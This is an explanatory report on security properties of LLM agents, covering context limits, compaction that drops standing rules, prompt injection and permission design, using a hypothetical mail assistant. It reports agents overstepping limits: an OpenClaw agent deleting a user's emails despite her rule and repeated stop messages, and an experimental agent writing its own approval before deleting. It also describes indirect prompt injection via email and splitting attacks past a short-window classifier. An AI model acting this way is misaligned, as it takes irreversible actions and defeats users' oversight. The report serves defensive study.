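# Security-relevant properties of large language model systems: context limits, varying outputs and agent permissions

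## What an LLM system consists of and where its security decisions are made

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and computes what text is likely to follow it. Chatbots, coding assistants and office assistants all consist of an LLM and the ordinary software around it, called the harness. The harness gives the model its text and, in many products, also carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or sending an email. An LLM that runs in a loop with tools for taking such actions is an agent.

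For a defender, an agent differs from ordinary software in three ways. It can act only on a limited amount of text. Its answer to the same request can vary between runs. It uses identities and permissions that someone has given it, for purposes it infers from text.

### The mail assistant

For example, a company might give each employee a mail assistant, an agent that reads the employee's incoming mail from any sender and can send mail from the employee's account. The company's instructions contain one standing rule, meaning an instruction that should hold for the whole session: "never send mail outside the company". The assistant uses a credential to reach the mail server, and in the simplest version of the system, that credential allows it to send mail to any address.

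Because context is limited, a long session can push the rule out of the text the model receives, or the rule can be lost in compaction, where a summary replaces the older history. Outputs also vary, so an assistant that followed the rule in a test may break it the next time the same request comes in. If it does, its permissions won't block the forbidden message, because the credential covers every address and the mail server will deliver the message like any other.

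### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to the finance team. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive for one response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mail assistant can work in much the same way. The context is a list of items: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request. Each message in it has a role.

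OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, defines these roles. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. User messages hold what the end user typed, though the role is also a catch-all for other data. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages hold whatever a program returned. Outside OpenAI, people often call the developer's instructions the system prompt, which in this example contains the mail rule. Many agents also load memory files, plain-text files of standing instructions that a user or team keeps on disk.

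Codex resends the whole conversation with every call to the model, so each request is self-contained. In a system built this way, the model has the mail rule on the tenth call only because the harness included it again in that request.

Software then converts the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each often a short word or part of a word. To the model a token is an integer that points into a fixed vocabulary. From the whole sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

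p(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

The system chooses one token from this distribution, usually with some randomness, appends it to the sequence and computes a new distribution, repeating until the response is complete. In the notation, the company's rule, the employee's request and a stranger's email all stand to the right of the bar as parts of one sequence, which matters for security because rules have no separate place.

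The response is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here the model's first call is to fetch the morning's mail. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness parses the call, runs the operation under the assistant's credential, appends the result to the context as a tool message and calls the model again. The context now contains text written by outsiders. The model next produces a call to send mail, with a recipient and a body, and the harness carries that out too. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message to the employee.

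| Step | What carries it out | What holds whatever the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the context | Harness | Which texts go in, in which order, under which role |
| Weighing instructions against each other | Model | Nothing |
| Choosing the tool, the recipient and the wording | Model | At most the form of the call, such as its required fields |
| Parsing and running the call | Harness | Any check the developer has placed here |
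| Accepting the request | Mail server | The limits of the credential |

The same restriction can appear as both text and code. Codex includes a developer message that describes its sandbox, the environment that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. The message helps the model avoid attempts that would fail. The sandbox would still block forbidden writes if a bug dropped the message, but without the sandbox, only the model's compliance with the message would protect the files.

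Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, normally before the response reaches the customer's application. A check in the customer's harness therefore comes too late to block those calls.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not access control

Access control checks each request and refuses any that its policy does not allow, regardless of why a program made it. A sentence in the prompt can also reduce unwanted actions, but it does so by changing the probabilities of the tokens the model generates next, often by a lot. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites a result in which removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%.

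Developers train models to respect such sentences. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, with system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. It gives tool output and quoted text no authority by default. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The ranking is a training goal, and no separate component stops an output that violates it.

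Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, classifies policies by whether the rule is strict or fuzzy and whether the mechanism enforcing it is hard (deterministic, often with guarantees) or soft (dependent on a model). Nobody has a deterministic test for flattery, so a rule against it has to rely on soft methods. Problems arise when a strict rule has only a soft mechanism, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. The paper's example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The agent's access allowed the deletion, and an ordinary access-control policy could have blocked it. The mail rule can also be enforced by a hard mechanism, because a program can compare a recipient's address with a list.

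Many written rules are harder to convert. Yan studied 481 public CLAUDE.md files, the memory files of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and asked how many of their security rules matched a control already built into the product. An estimated 4.4% did under the strictest standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule, and up to about 16% did under looser standards. For example, a permission rule can block the exact command in "Never run npm publish". No built-in control matches "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and do not inspect what a commit contains. The developer gets no signal about which of these rules is enforced. The sample is a slice of search results, and some teams surely enforce their rules elsewhere, for example with a secret scanner, so the figures do not measure the share of rules that go unprotected. They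 do suggest that a defender should check each rule separately.

Models sometimes choose a tool even when their context explicitly prohibits it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested adversarial cases in which the forbidden tool was also the one best suited to the task, and models chose it in 4 to 37% of them. The two ends of that range come from small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. General capability benchmarks did not predict which model would obey the prohibition.

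Wording and configuration affect the rates just as much. In the experiments in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a memory record told agents to preserve certain files, while the system prompt did not forbid deletion. One fixed attack wording that named the protected directory succeeded at rates of 40 to 100%, while many wordings that did not name it averaged 12.9%. With a system prompt that prohibited deletion, the rate was 1.76%, but the requests were also new, so the difference cannot be attributed to the prohibition alone. The researchers also tested deterministic checks on what each credential covered, and in 1,350 trials no file outside a credential's scope was deleted. This was a functional test of the checks, so the result is not directly comparable with the attack rates, but it shows that code can give a different kind of assurance.

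A low failure rate may be good enough against accidents, but it protects much less against an attacker. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a check correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. They compare relying on such a check to building memory protection on a processor flag that works only with some probability.

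### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the fact that the model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. An attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an outsider could send the employee a message whose text reads like a request to forward recent correspondence to an outside address. The outsider doesn't need access to the assistant, because the assistant fetches the message itself. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

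David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) warns against the comparison that the name "prompt injection" invites. SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Databases distinguish commands from data, so developers could cure SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass user input in a form the database never treats as a command. An LLM has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Marking the untrusted parts of the context and training models to ignore commands inside them both reduce the risk of prompt injection, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove it.

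Role labels do not reliably supply the missing distinction, because the style of a text can outweigh its label inside the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested the labels' effect by training classifiers on the model's internal activations. The training text was identical under each role label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "own reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

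A developer also cannot simply have the model ignore every instruction that arrives from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents need some of these instructions, such as those in a tool's documentation, which is supposed to change what the agent does. An employee may also want the assistant to act on a colleague's emailed request. Useful instructions differ from attacks in where they came from and how much they change the task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from.

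*Agentic AI and Security*, an October 2025 article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, describes a quick test by the programmer Simon Willison, in which the danger is greatest where an agent combines access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three through the mailbox alone.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a version of this problem from long before LLMs. At the timesharing company Tymshare, a compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging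 output overwrote the billing information.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence on its home directory, and no way to state which it was using for a given write. The mail assistant is in the compiler's position. The outsider cannot send mail from the employee's account, but the assistant can, and the mail server receives a valid credential.

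Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold another for its statistics file, and it would use the matching capability for each write. This works because the programmer knows whom each write is for. An LLM has to infer that from the text, and if it has mistaken a stranger's sentence for the employee's, it will use the employee's authority to do what the stranger wants. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies and emphasises deterministic safeguards outside the model.

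One such safeguard, which David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower an LLM's privileges to those of the party whose information it is processing. Applied strictly, this would bar the mail assistant from sending anything from the employee's account while a stranger's message is in its context. This is safe but rules out much of what people want a mail assistant to do.

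A narrower control is to have the harness or the mail server compare every recipient with the company's own domains and refuse the rest. This check works whether or not the rule is still in the context, and regardless of who wrote the text that led to the call. But it covers only email. If the mail assistant could also load web pages, a request for an image could carry data out in its address, which the recipient check would not cover. Codex's sandbox has a similar limit. It applies to the shell tool that Codex itself provides, but tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models, have to enforce their own limits.

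## The context window and what happens when it fills

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both input and output. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* counts the input, the visible answer and any reasoning tokens, which some models generate before they answer. The mail assistant's input is the whole context, including the tool descriptions and every email fetched during the session. The employee sees only the conversation, so the window can be nearly full while the chat still looks short.

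### Why the window is limited

Longer inputs need more computation. An LLM relates each token to earlier ones in a step called attention. In full attention, the original form, every token attends to all the tokens before it, so an input of n tokens involves about n²/2 pairs, or 20 billion for 200,000 tokens. Doubling the length quadruples the work. Many newer models do less of this work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the examples of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, open models with three layers of linear attention, which needs less computation, for each layer of full attention.

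Memory is another constraint. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the server stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers and stores 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that makes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 17 GB for a full window of 128,000 tokens, slightly more than the model's own weights. Some serving software discards less useful entries from this store. But *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent developers often reach the model through someone else's servers and so cannot use such methods. They can still control the text their harness sends.

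A model learns from texts up to some maximum length and can become unreliable on longer ones, so developers usually train it further on long texts before they offer a longer window. Even within the limit, accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, which is one reason many harnesses act before the window is full.

### Current sizes and prices

Epoch AI's 2026 comparison lists a maximum context window of 1.05 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude models. When a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges 2 times its normal price for input and 1.5 times for output. Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length.

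Epoch AI also measured how long the models took to produce their first token. According to its fitted curves, adding 10,000 tokens to GPT-5.6 Sol's input increases the delay by 0.14 seconds when the input is 100,000 tokens long and by 0.32 seconds when it is a million tokens long. For Claude Sonnet 5, the delay grows by 0.13 seconds at either length. This suggests that full attention plays a much smaller part in Anthropic's models, though response times are only indirect evidence about a model's design.

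Newer models have similar windows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a window of 1.05 million tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* price list shows $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for short contexts, and $20 and $75 for long ones. Because the higher rate applies to the whole request, an input of 270,000 tokens costs $2.70 and one of 280,000 costs $5.60. Epoch AI found the same upward curve in Astra's response times. GPT-6.1 Sol's curve was flatter, with a quadratic term 59% smaller than GPT-6 Sol's. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a 1-million-token window and costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

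The usable window is often smaller than the advertised one. By default, Codex compacts a conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what GPT-5.6 models support. The window can also depend on the host. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 on the company's own API and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, Claude Code compacts a conversation that grows past 200,000 tokens if the user's plan covers the long window only through extra credits and the user has not turned them on. An overflow test is therefore informative only if it uses the same host, plan and settings as the deployed system.

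### A token budget for the mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant has a 200,000-token window and its harness compacts at 80%, or 160,000 tokens. The system prompt takes 4,000 tokens. Each of the assistant's 40 tools has a 482-token description, close to the 477-token average that Sentry's *Token Cost Tracking* gives for the 19 tools on the company's MCP server. An average email takes 2,500 tokens.

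Fixed cost: 4,000 + 40 × 482 = 23,280 tokens

Left for emails: 160,000 − 23,280 = 136,720 tokens

Number of emails: 136,720 ÷ 2,500 = 54.7

So the 55th email triggers compaction. Some employees receive that many in a day, and the assistant's own replies, tool calls and reasoning would lower the number. Senders also decide how long their emails are, so an outsider can influence when the harness starts discarding text. If each email were 25,000 tokens long, the sixth would trigger compaction. A 1-million-token window with the same trigger would hold 310 average emails, so it only postpones the problem.

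Tool descriptions can take up far more space than they do in the mail assistant. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), which draws on three public audits, reports that the full GitHub server has 93 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens. Adding that server to the mail assistant would cut the number of emails that fit in the window from 54 to 32. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), 98 tool descriptions filled 60 to 73% of a 32,768-token window in the first request, though the models never called 39 of those tools in the scored trials.

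The drone paper lists three remedies: offering fewer tools, letting the model look up a tool's description when it needs it, and having the model write a short program that calls the tools. Cutting the mail assistant from 40 tools to 10 would make room for only six more emails. Security is a better reason to cut them, because an attacker who injects an instruction could try to use any tool the assistant can call. Looking up descriptions on demand saves space but doesn't reduce the number of tools the assistant can call.

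### What harnesses do at the limit

| Response to a full window | What is lost | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | No text, but the task stops | The calling software, through an error |
| Drop the oldest turns | The start of the conversation, including any rules given there | Often nobody |
| Keep the first and last parts | The middle | The model, if a marker shows the cut |
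| Summarise | Whatever the summary omits | Sometimes the user, but without details |
| Evict structured pieces | Old tool results and records of finished work | The model, if placeholders remain |
| Move facts to files | Immediate access to the text | The model, if the harness lists the files |

OpenAI's API rejects oversized inputs by default. *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, describes a truncation setting that is normally disabled, so an input that exceeds the context window causes an error. With Anthropic's newer models, the API accepts a request if the input fits, even if the longest permitted output might not. If generation then fills the window, it stops, and the response gives the full window as the reason. A harness that ignores this field may treat an incomplete answer as complete.

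With truncation set to "auto", OpenAI's API drops the oldest items when a conversation gets too long. On some models it starts before the input fills the context window, because it reserves space for the largest possible output. In a forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported cuts at about 75,000 tokens on several models, far below their limits. The API's response includes the truncation setting, but OpenAI documents no field that lists the dropped messages. A harness can count the tokens before sending and raise an alert if the API reports a much smaller input. If early messages contain rules, leaving truncation disabled is safer, because a request that is too long then returns an error, which is harder to overlook than missing messages.

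A rule can also disappear without any overflow. OpenAI's API has a separate field for the developer's instructions, and instructions sent in that field do not carry over to a request that continues from an earlier response. If the harness sent the mail rule in that field only with the first request, the assistant would not receive it with the second.

**Keeping the first and last parts.** Instructions often come first and the current task last, so some harnesses cut the middle. OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal assistant, does this within individual items. *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, a walkthrough of its code, describes how it shortens tool results of more than 4,000 characters to their first and last 1,500. When a file that sets out the agent's personality or the user's preferences is too long, OpenClaw gives 70% of the space to the beginning, 20% to the end and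 the rest to a marker. A rule in the middle of such a file could be missing from every session.

Most popular agents summarise the conversation history to free space in the context window. Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the history with that summary. It then displays a warning that long conversations and repeated summarising can reduce accuracy, but doesn't identify what the summary left out.

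A harness could keep the full record and summarise it from scratch for every request, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to reduce an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens would cost $13, and that writing the summary would take about 26 minutes. Harnesses therefore keep each summary and base the next one on it. A rule left out of one summary is missing from later ones too, unless the harness puts it back.

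*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) proposes a method in which the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When the context exceeds its budget, ordinary code removes material from the oldest finished action first, because the results of an action, such as an edited file, still exist outside the context. The code never removes the system prompt or the user's messages.

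In one experiment, an agent worked through the 89 tasks of a coding benchmark, Terminal Bench 2.0, in a single session with an 80,000-token budget. Its average accuracy was 68.25%, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. The tasks were independent, so the agent could succeed without remembering earlier ones. The experiment also did not test whether the agent kept to standing rules. The method relies on the agent's labels, and a wrong label can cause material to be removed too early. If nothing more can safely be removed, the design calls for reporting the problem, but the published algorithm only exits its loop, so a developer would have to add the alert.

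A simpler version clears only old tool results. OpenClaw replaces them with a placeholder once the context passes half of the window, and leaves the last three assistant turns alone. This suits the mail assistant, which can fetch an old email again. However, clearing an email removes the text that would show an outsider had prompted the assistant's remarks about it, while the remarks themselves stay in the context.

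*Building an internal agent* describes one company's harness, which moves messages of more than 10,000 tokens into files and leaves only the first 1,000 tokens of each in the context. After compaction, the harness also saves the old context as a file. The saved information affects the output only if the model opens the file. This works better for reference material than for prohibitions, because once a rule is no longer in the context, there may be nothing to prompt the model to look it up.

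Before compaction, OpenClaw gives the agent an extra turn to write notes to memory files, which later sessions load automatically. The turn is silent, so the user may not notice what the agent has saved. If the notes include an instruction from a stranger's email, that instruction can outlast the session.

### When a safety classifier has a shorter window

Many systems use a second model to screen what the main model reads or does, and the second model's context window may be much shorter. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M, a classifier that detects prompt injection and related attacks, has a window of 512 tokens, according to its model card. If the surrounding software cuts a 2,500-token email to that length, the classifier checks about a fifth of it, while the main model still reads the whole email.

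Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. The email needs five segments, or six if neighbouring segments overlap by 64 tokens to reduce the chance that a boundary splits an instruction. Even then, an attack spread over several segments may look harmless in each one.

More segments also mean more false alarms. On Meta's English benchmark of jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's safety training, the classifier caught 97.5% of attacks at a threshold where it flagged 1% of harmless inputs. If each segment independently had the same 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag about 5% of harmless five-segment emails, or two or three of the 54.

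In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. If the conversation is too long for the classifier and Claude Code cannot compact it, Claude Code asks the user to decide in an interactive session. In an unattended run with no way to ask, the action does not go ahead.

### Resource exhaustion

Long inputs use server capacity and cost money even when the model does nothing harmful with them. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in the security organisation OWASP's list of major risks for LLM applications, describes attackers who slow a service down by repeatedly sending inputs larger than the window. Attackers can also cause "denial of wallet" by running up the bill of a service that pays per use.

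The mail assistant is vulnerable to this because its harness resends the conversation with every call. If it fetches the 54 emails one at a time and calls the model after each, the calls contain about 5 million input tokens in total, although the emails contain only 135,000. This would cost about $50 at GPT-6 Astra's normal input price. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and cached, so perfect caching would reduce the cost to about $7. Anyone who can email the employee can increase the cost by sending more emails.

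OWASP recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts and monitoring for unusual consumption. A quota for each employee would protect the company's budget, but one persistent sender could use up an employee's quota and leave them without an assistant. This is harder if the harness also enforces a token limit for each sender before an email enters the context, though an attacker may use several addresses. A cap on tool calls, like the one in the harness in *Building an internal agent*, stops a single task from running indefinitely.

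Developers also have to decide what happens when the quota system fails. Anthropic's gateway for Claude apps blocks requests if it cannot read its spending records, which protects the budget but interrupts legitimate work.

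## How summarising the history deletes safety rules

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She included the rule "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started trashing emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts, including a screenshot in which she tells the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it keeps issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

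Yue blamed compaction, writing that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction. Outsiders have not been able to check her explanation because, according to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, no session logs, full transcript or postmortem from the developers are public. Yue also mentioned a possible second cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and had not worked out whether she missed one. Such an instruction might have led the agent to act even with her rule still in the context.

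Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just put the instruction back into the context, so the reply does not show whether the rule was there during the deletions. The screenshots document the commands and the ineffective stop messages, but the claim that compaction played a role rests on Yue's explanation.

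Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue's rule was only in the chat, whereas text in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. It also reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, the harness would have acted on that word, while her longer messages may have reached the model as more text to consider.

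### Repeating the incident as an experiment

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around Yue's account. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent had a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and a deletion tool that required no approval. The user asked it to suggest deletions and not to delete anything until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Continue", none of which authorised a deletion.

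The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The number fell to 13 of 100 when the first message after compaction repeated the rule.

The researchers also checked whether the rule was still in the summary. It was in 25 of the 100 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the other 75:

Violation rate when the summary lost the rule: 28 ÷ 75 = 37%

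Violation rate when the summary kept the rule: 2 ÷ 25 = 8%

The sample is smaller than it appears. The researchers produced only 20 summaries and continued each with five different phrases, so the 25 sessions that kept the rule come from five summaries. The zero rate before compaction also comes from 20 separate runs, so the true rate could be several per cent.

OpenClaw's summarising prompt has a section for constraints and preferences that the user mentioned. Even so, 15 of the 20 summaries omitted the rule. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. This looked like an order to delete, and the agent deleted ten emails.

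Repeating the rule did not prevent every violation, and a change in the task may be one reason. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### Why the summariser matters more than the agent

After compaction, the agent model works from the summary and whatever the harness adds to it. Let L be the probability that the summary loses a rule, a the violation rate without the rule, and b the violation rate with it. Then:

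violation rate = L × a + (1 − L) × b

For the inbox experiment, this gives 0.75 × 0.373 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.30. The summariser determines L, while a and b depend on the agent model and the task. If the agent usually obeys rules it can see, b is small and the violation rate is close to L × a. A better agent model may not reduce a by much when the rule is specific to one company, because nothing else in the context marks the action as forbidden.

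In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each scenario starts with a rule, continues with ordinary work and ends with a request that the rule forbids. One rule bans the mail assistant from sending email outside the company. A program, rather than a model, checks the tool call in each episode for violations, for example by looking at the recipient's domain.

The models broke no rules when they had the full history, but broke them in 30% of episodes after one compaction. Each of these figures is based on only 189 episodes, because Chen's total of 1,323 is divided among seven experimental conditions. In a further run with five of the models and twice as many repetitions, the rate of rule-breaking rose by 37 percentage points after compaction, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

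Chen also ran the tasks without stating a rule, and the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time. Stating the rule therefore lowered the violation rate by 47 percentage points, and compaction raised it again by 30. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the violation rate was higher after compaction (59%) than with no rule (37%). Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, since the summary may present the forbidden task as normal pending work. This is plausible, but the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is only six episodes out of 27.

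Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules but by only 6 points for general safety norms. The models sent the forbidden external email in 13 of 21 episodes and made purchases above a $100 limit in 9 of 21. They never disclosed a customer's social security number or turned off audit logging. They had presumably learned in training to refuse such requests, so losing the rule changed little. A company that tests its agent only with obviously dangerous requests could therefore miss the problem.

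Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, to separate the summariser's effect from the agent's. The table gives the violation rates on the five company-specific tasks, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

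GLM-5.1 looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rules in 8 of 15 episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's. Averaged over the three agents, the violation rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. Averaged over the three summarisers, it was 56% with DeepSeek as the agent, 38% with GLM and 29% with Claude. The choice of agent mattered too, but the rate varied about twice as much between summarisers. Each pairing of agent and summariser had too few episodes for exact comparisons, but the gap between GLM's summaries and the others is probably too large to be due to chance. A team that switches to a cheaper model for summaries could make its agent less safe without changing the agent model.

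Another test with GLM suggests that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM never broke the rule when it was in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violation rate returned to zero.

Chen used a model to judge whether summaries kept the rule. Violations occurred in none of the 90 episodes where the model judged that the rule had survived, and in 38% of the 315 where it judged that the rule had been lost. These verdicts are less reliable than the violation counts. When Chen had three models judge a smaller set, pairs of them agreed only 62 to 83% of the time, and one marked every rule as lost, though the majority verdicts still showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues have stronger support for their judge, GPT-5.4, which matched a human annotator on all 50 summaries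 they compared.

### How often summaries lose rules

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test suite with 15 standing rules, such as drafting emails without sending them or giving measurements in metric units. They added one rule at a time to the first user message of a long history, then compacted it. The histories came from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research sessions. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

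That average combines very different methods. Two of the eight set-ups don't summarise at all. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost practically every rule. Averaging the published results by group shows that the four set-ups using open-weight models as summarisers kept about 9% of the rules, while the two using GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model tested on longer histories, kept about 50%. Even with the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research sessions and 7% in chats.

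The chat results probably overstate the problem. Each of the shorter chat histories joins about 128 separate conversations, and few users would expect a rule from the first conversation to apply in the last. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 rules that people had written in real GitHub issues before coding agents worked on those issues.

Safety rules are lost partly because summaries barely grow with the history. On the tool-using sessions, one of the open-weight summarisers wrote about 670 tokens for a 10,000-token history and about 860 for a 100,000-token history. Across the suite, the 100,000-token histories shrank by a factor of 182 on average. Retention on the tool-using sessions reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew.

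The position of the rule also mattered. With the best open-weight summariser, 36% of rules in tool-using sessions survived if they came at the start, 57% if in the middle and 80% if in the last user message. The researchers think this is because the instruction to summarise comes right after the history, so late rules are closest to it. People tend to state standing rules at the start, where rules survived least often.

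Stronger wording helped a little. With one summariser, calling the rule important and saying that it applied for the rest of the session raised retention from 9% to 24%. Repeating a rule also helped, but going beyond about 30 repetitions added little. Instructing the summariser to preserve every standing rule raised retention on the chats from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. A developer should add such an instruction, but the summariser would still omit most of these rules.

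Chen also varied the length limit on summaries. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a limit of 15 words, 23% survived and the rate was 28%. Few products would use a 15-word summary, and Chen deliberately set tight limits in the main experiment, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of the rate in a typical deployment. But Chen's histories were short. The summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests were much longer, yet they lost most rules because they had to cover far more text.

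Compacting earlier makes each summary easier but means more summaries in a long session. If a summariser keeps a rule 90% of the time and each round is independent, the probability that the rule survives ten rounds is 0.9^10, or 35%. The real figure could be higher, because a rule that survives the first round is then in a short text. But Chen found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

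Chen also found the problem in published agent frameworks, running 20 episodes per combination. With DeepSeek, the violation rate was 65% in LangGraph with a summarising step and 95% with the summariser from LangMem, a related memory library. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages dropped the rule every time, and the violation rate was 100%. GLM, which broke no rules after compaction in Chen's main experiment, broke them in 70% of episodes with LangMem. The summarising prompt and settings can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

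Hostile content in the history can make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

### When a missing rule changes nothing

A lost rule does not always lead to a violation. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran 90 trials with five models, including cases where a rule was missing or damaged, and no model proposed a forbidden action. This is probably because the requests were neutral, such as finishing some repository maintenance, and an agent could carry them out without doing anything the rule covered. In contrast, Chen's final requests asked for the forbidden action itself, and Wang and colleagues' agent was already choosing emails to delete. In the formula above, a is close to zero for the neutral requests and much higher for the others.

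The mail assistant could therefore lose its rule early in the morning and still behave well for hours, until the employee asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Good behaviour in the meantime is poor evidence that the rule is still there. A better test is to look for the rule in the context that the harness sends after compaction.

A rule can survive summarising in a weaker form, so searching the summary for a few key words is not enough to check that the rule is intact. In Santos-Grueiro's example, a rule allows an agent to delete release files only after a particular verification succeeds. A summary that says to clean up files "when appropriate" still looks like a rule but permits deletions that the original forbids. A rule can also keep its wording but end up attached to the wrong object, though Santos-Grueiro found less evidence of this.

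### Keeping rules outside the summary

The safest place for a rule is text that the harness does not summarise, which in many frameworks includes system messages. Chen stated the same rules in four places and then compacted the history. Violations did not increase when the rules were in a preserved system message, but they rose by 50 points when the rules were in a user instruction, 45 when they were in a memory entry and 33 when they were in a tool result.

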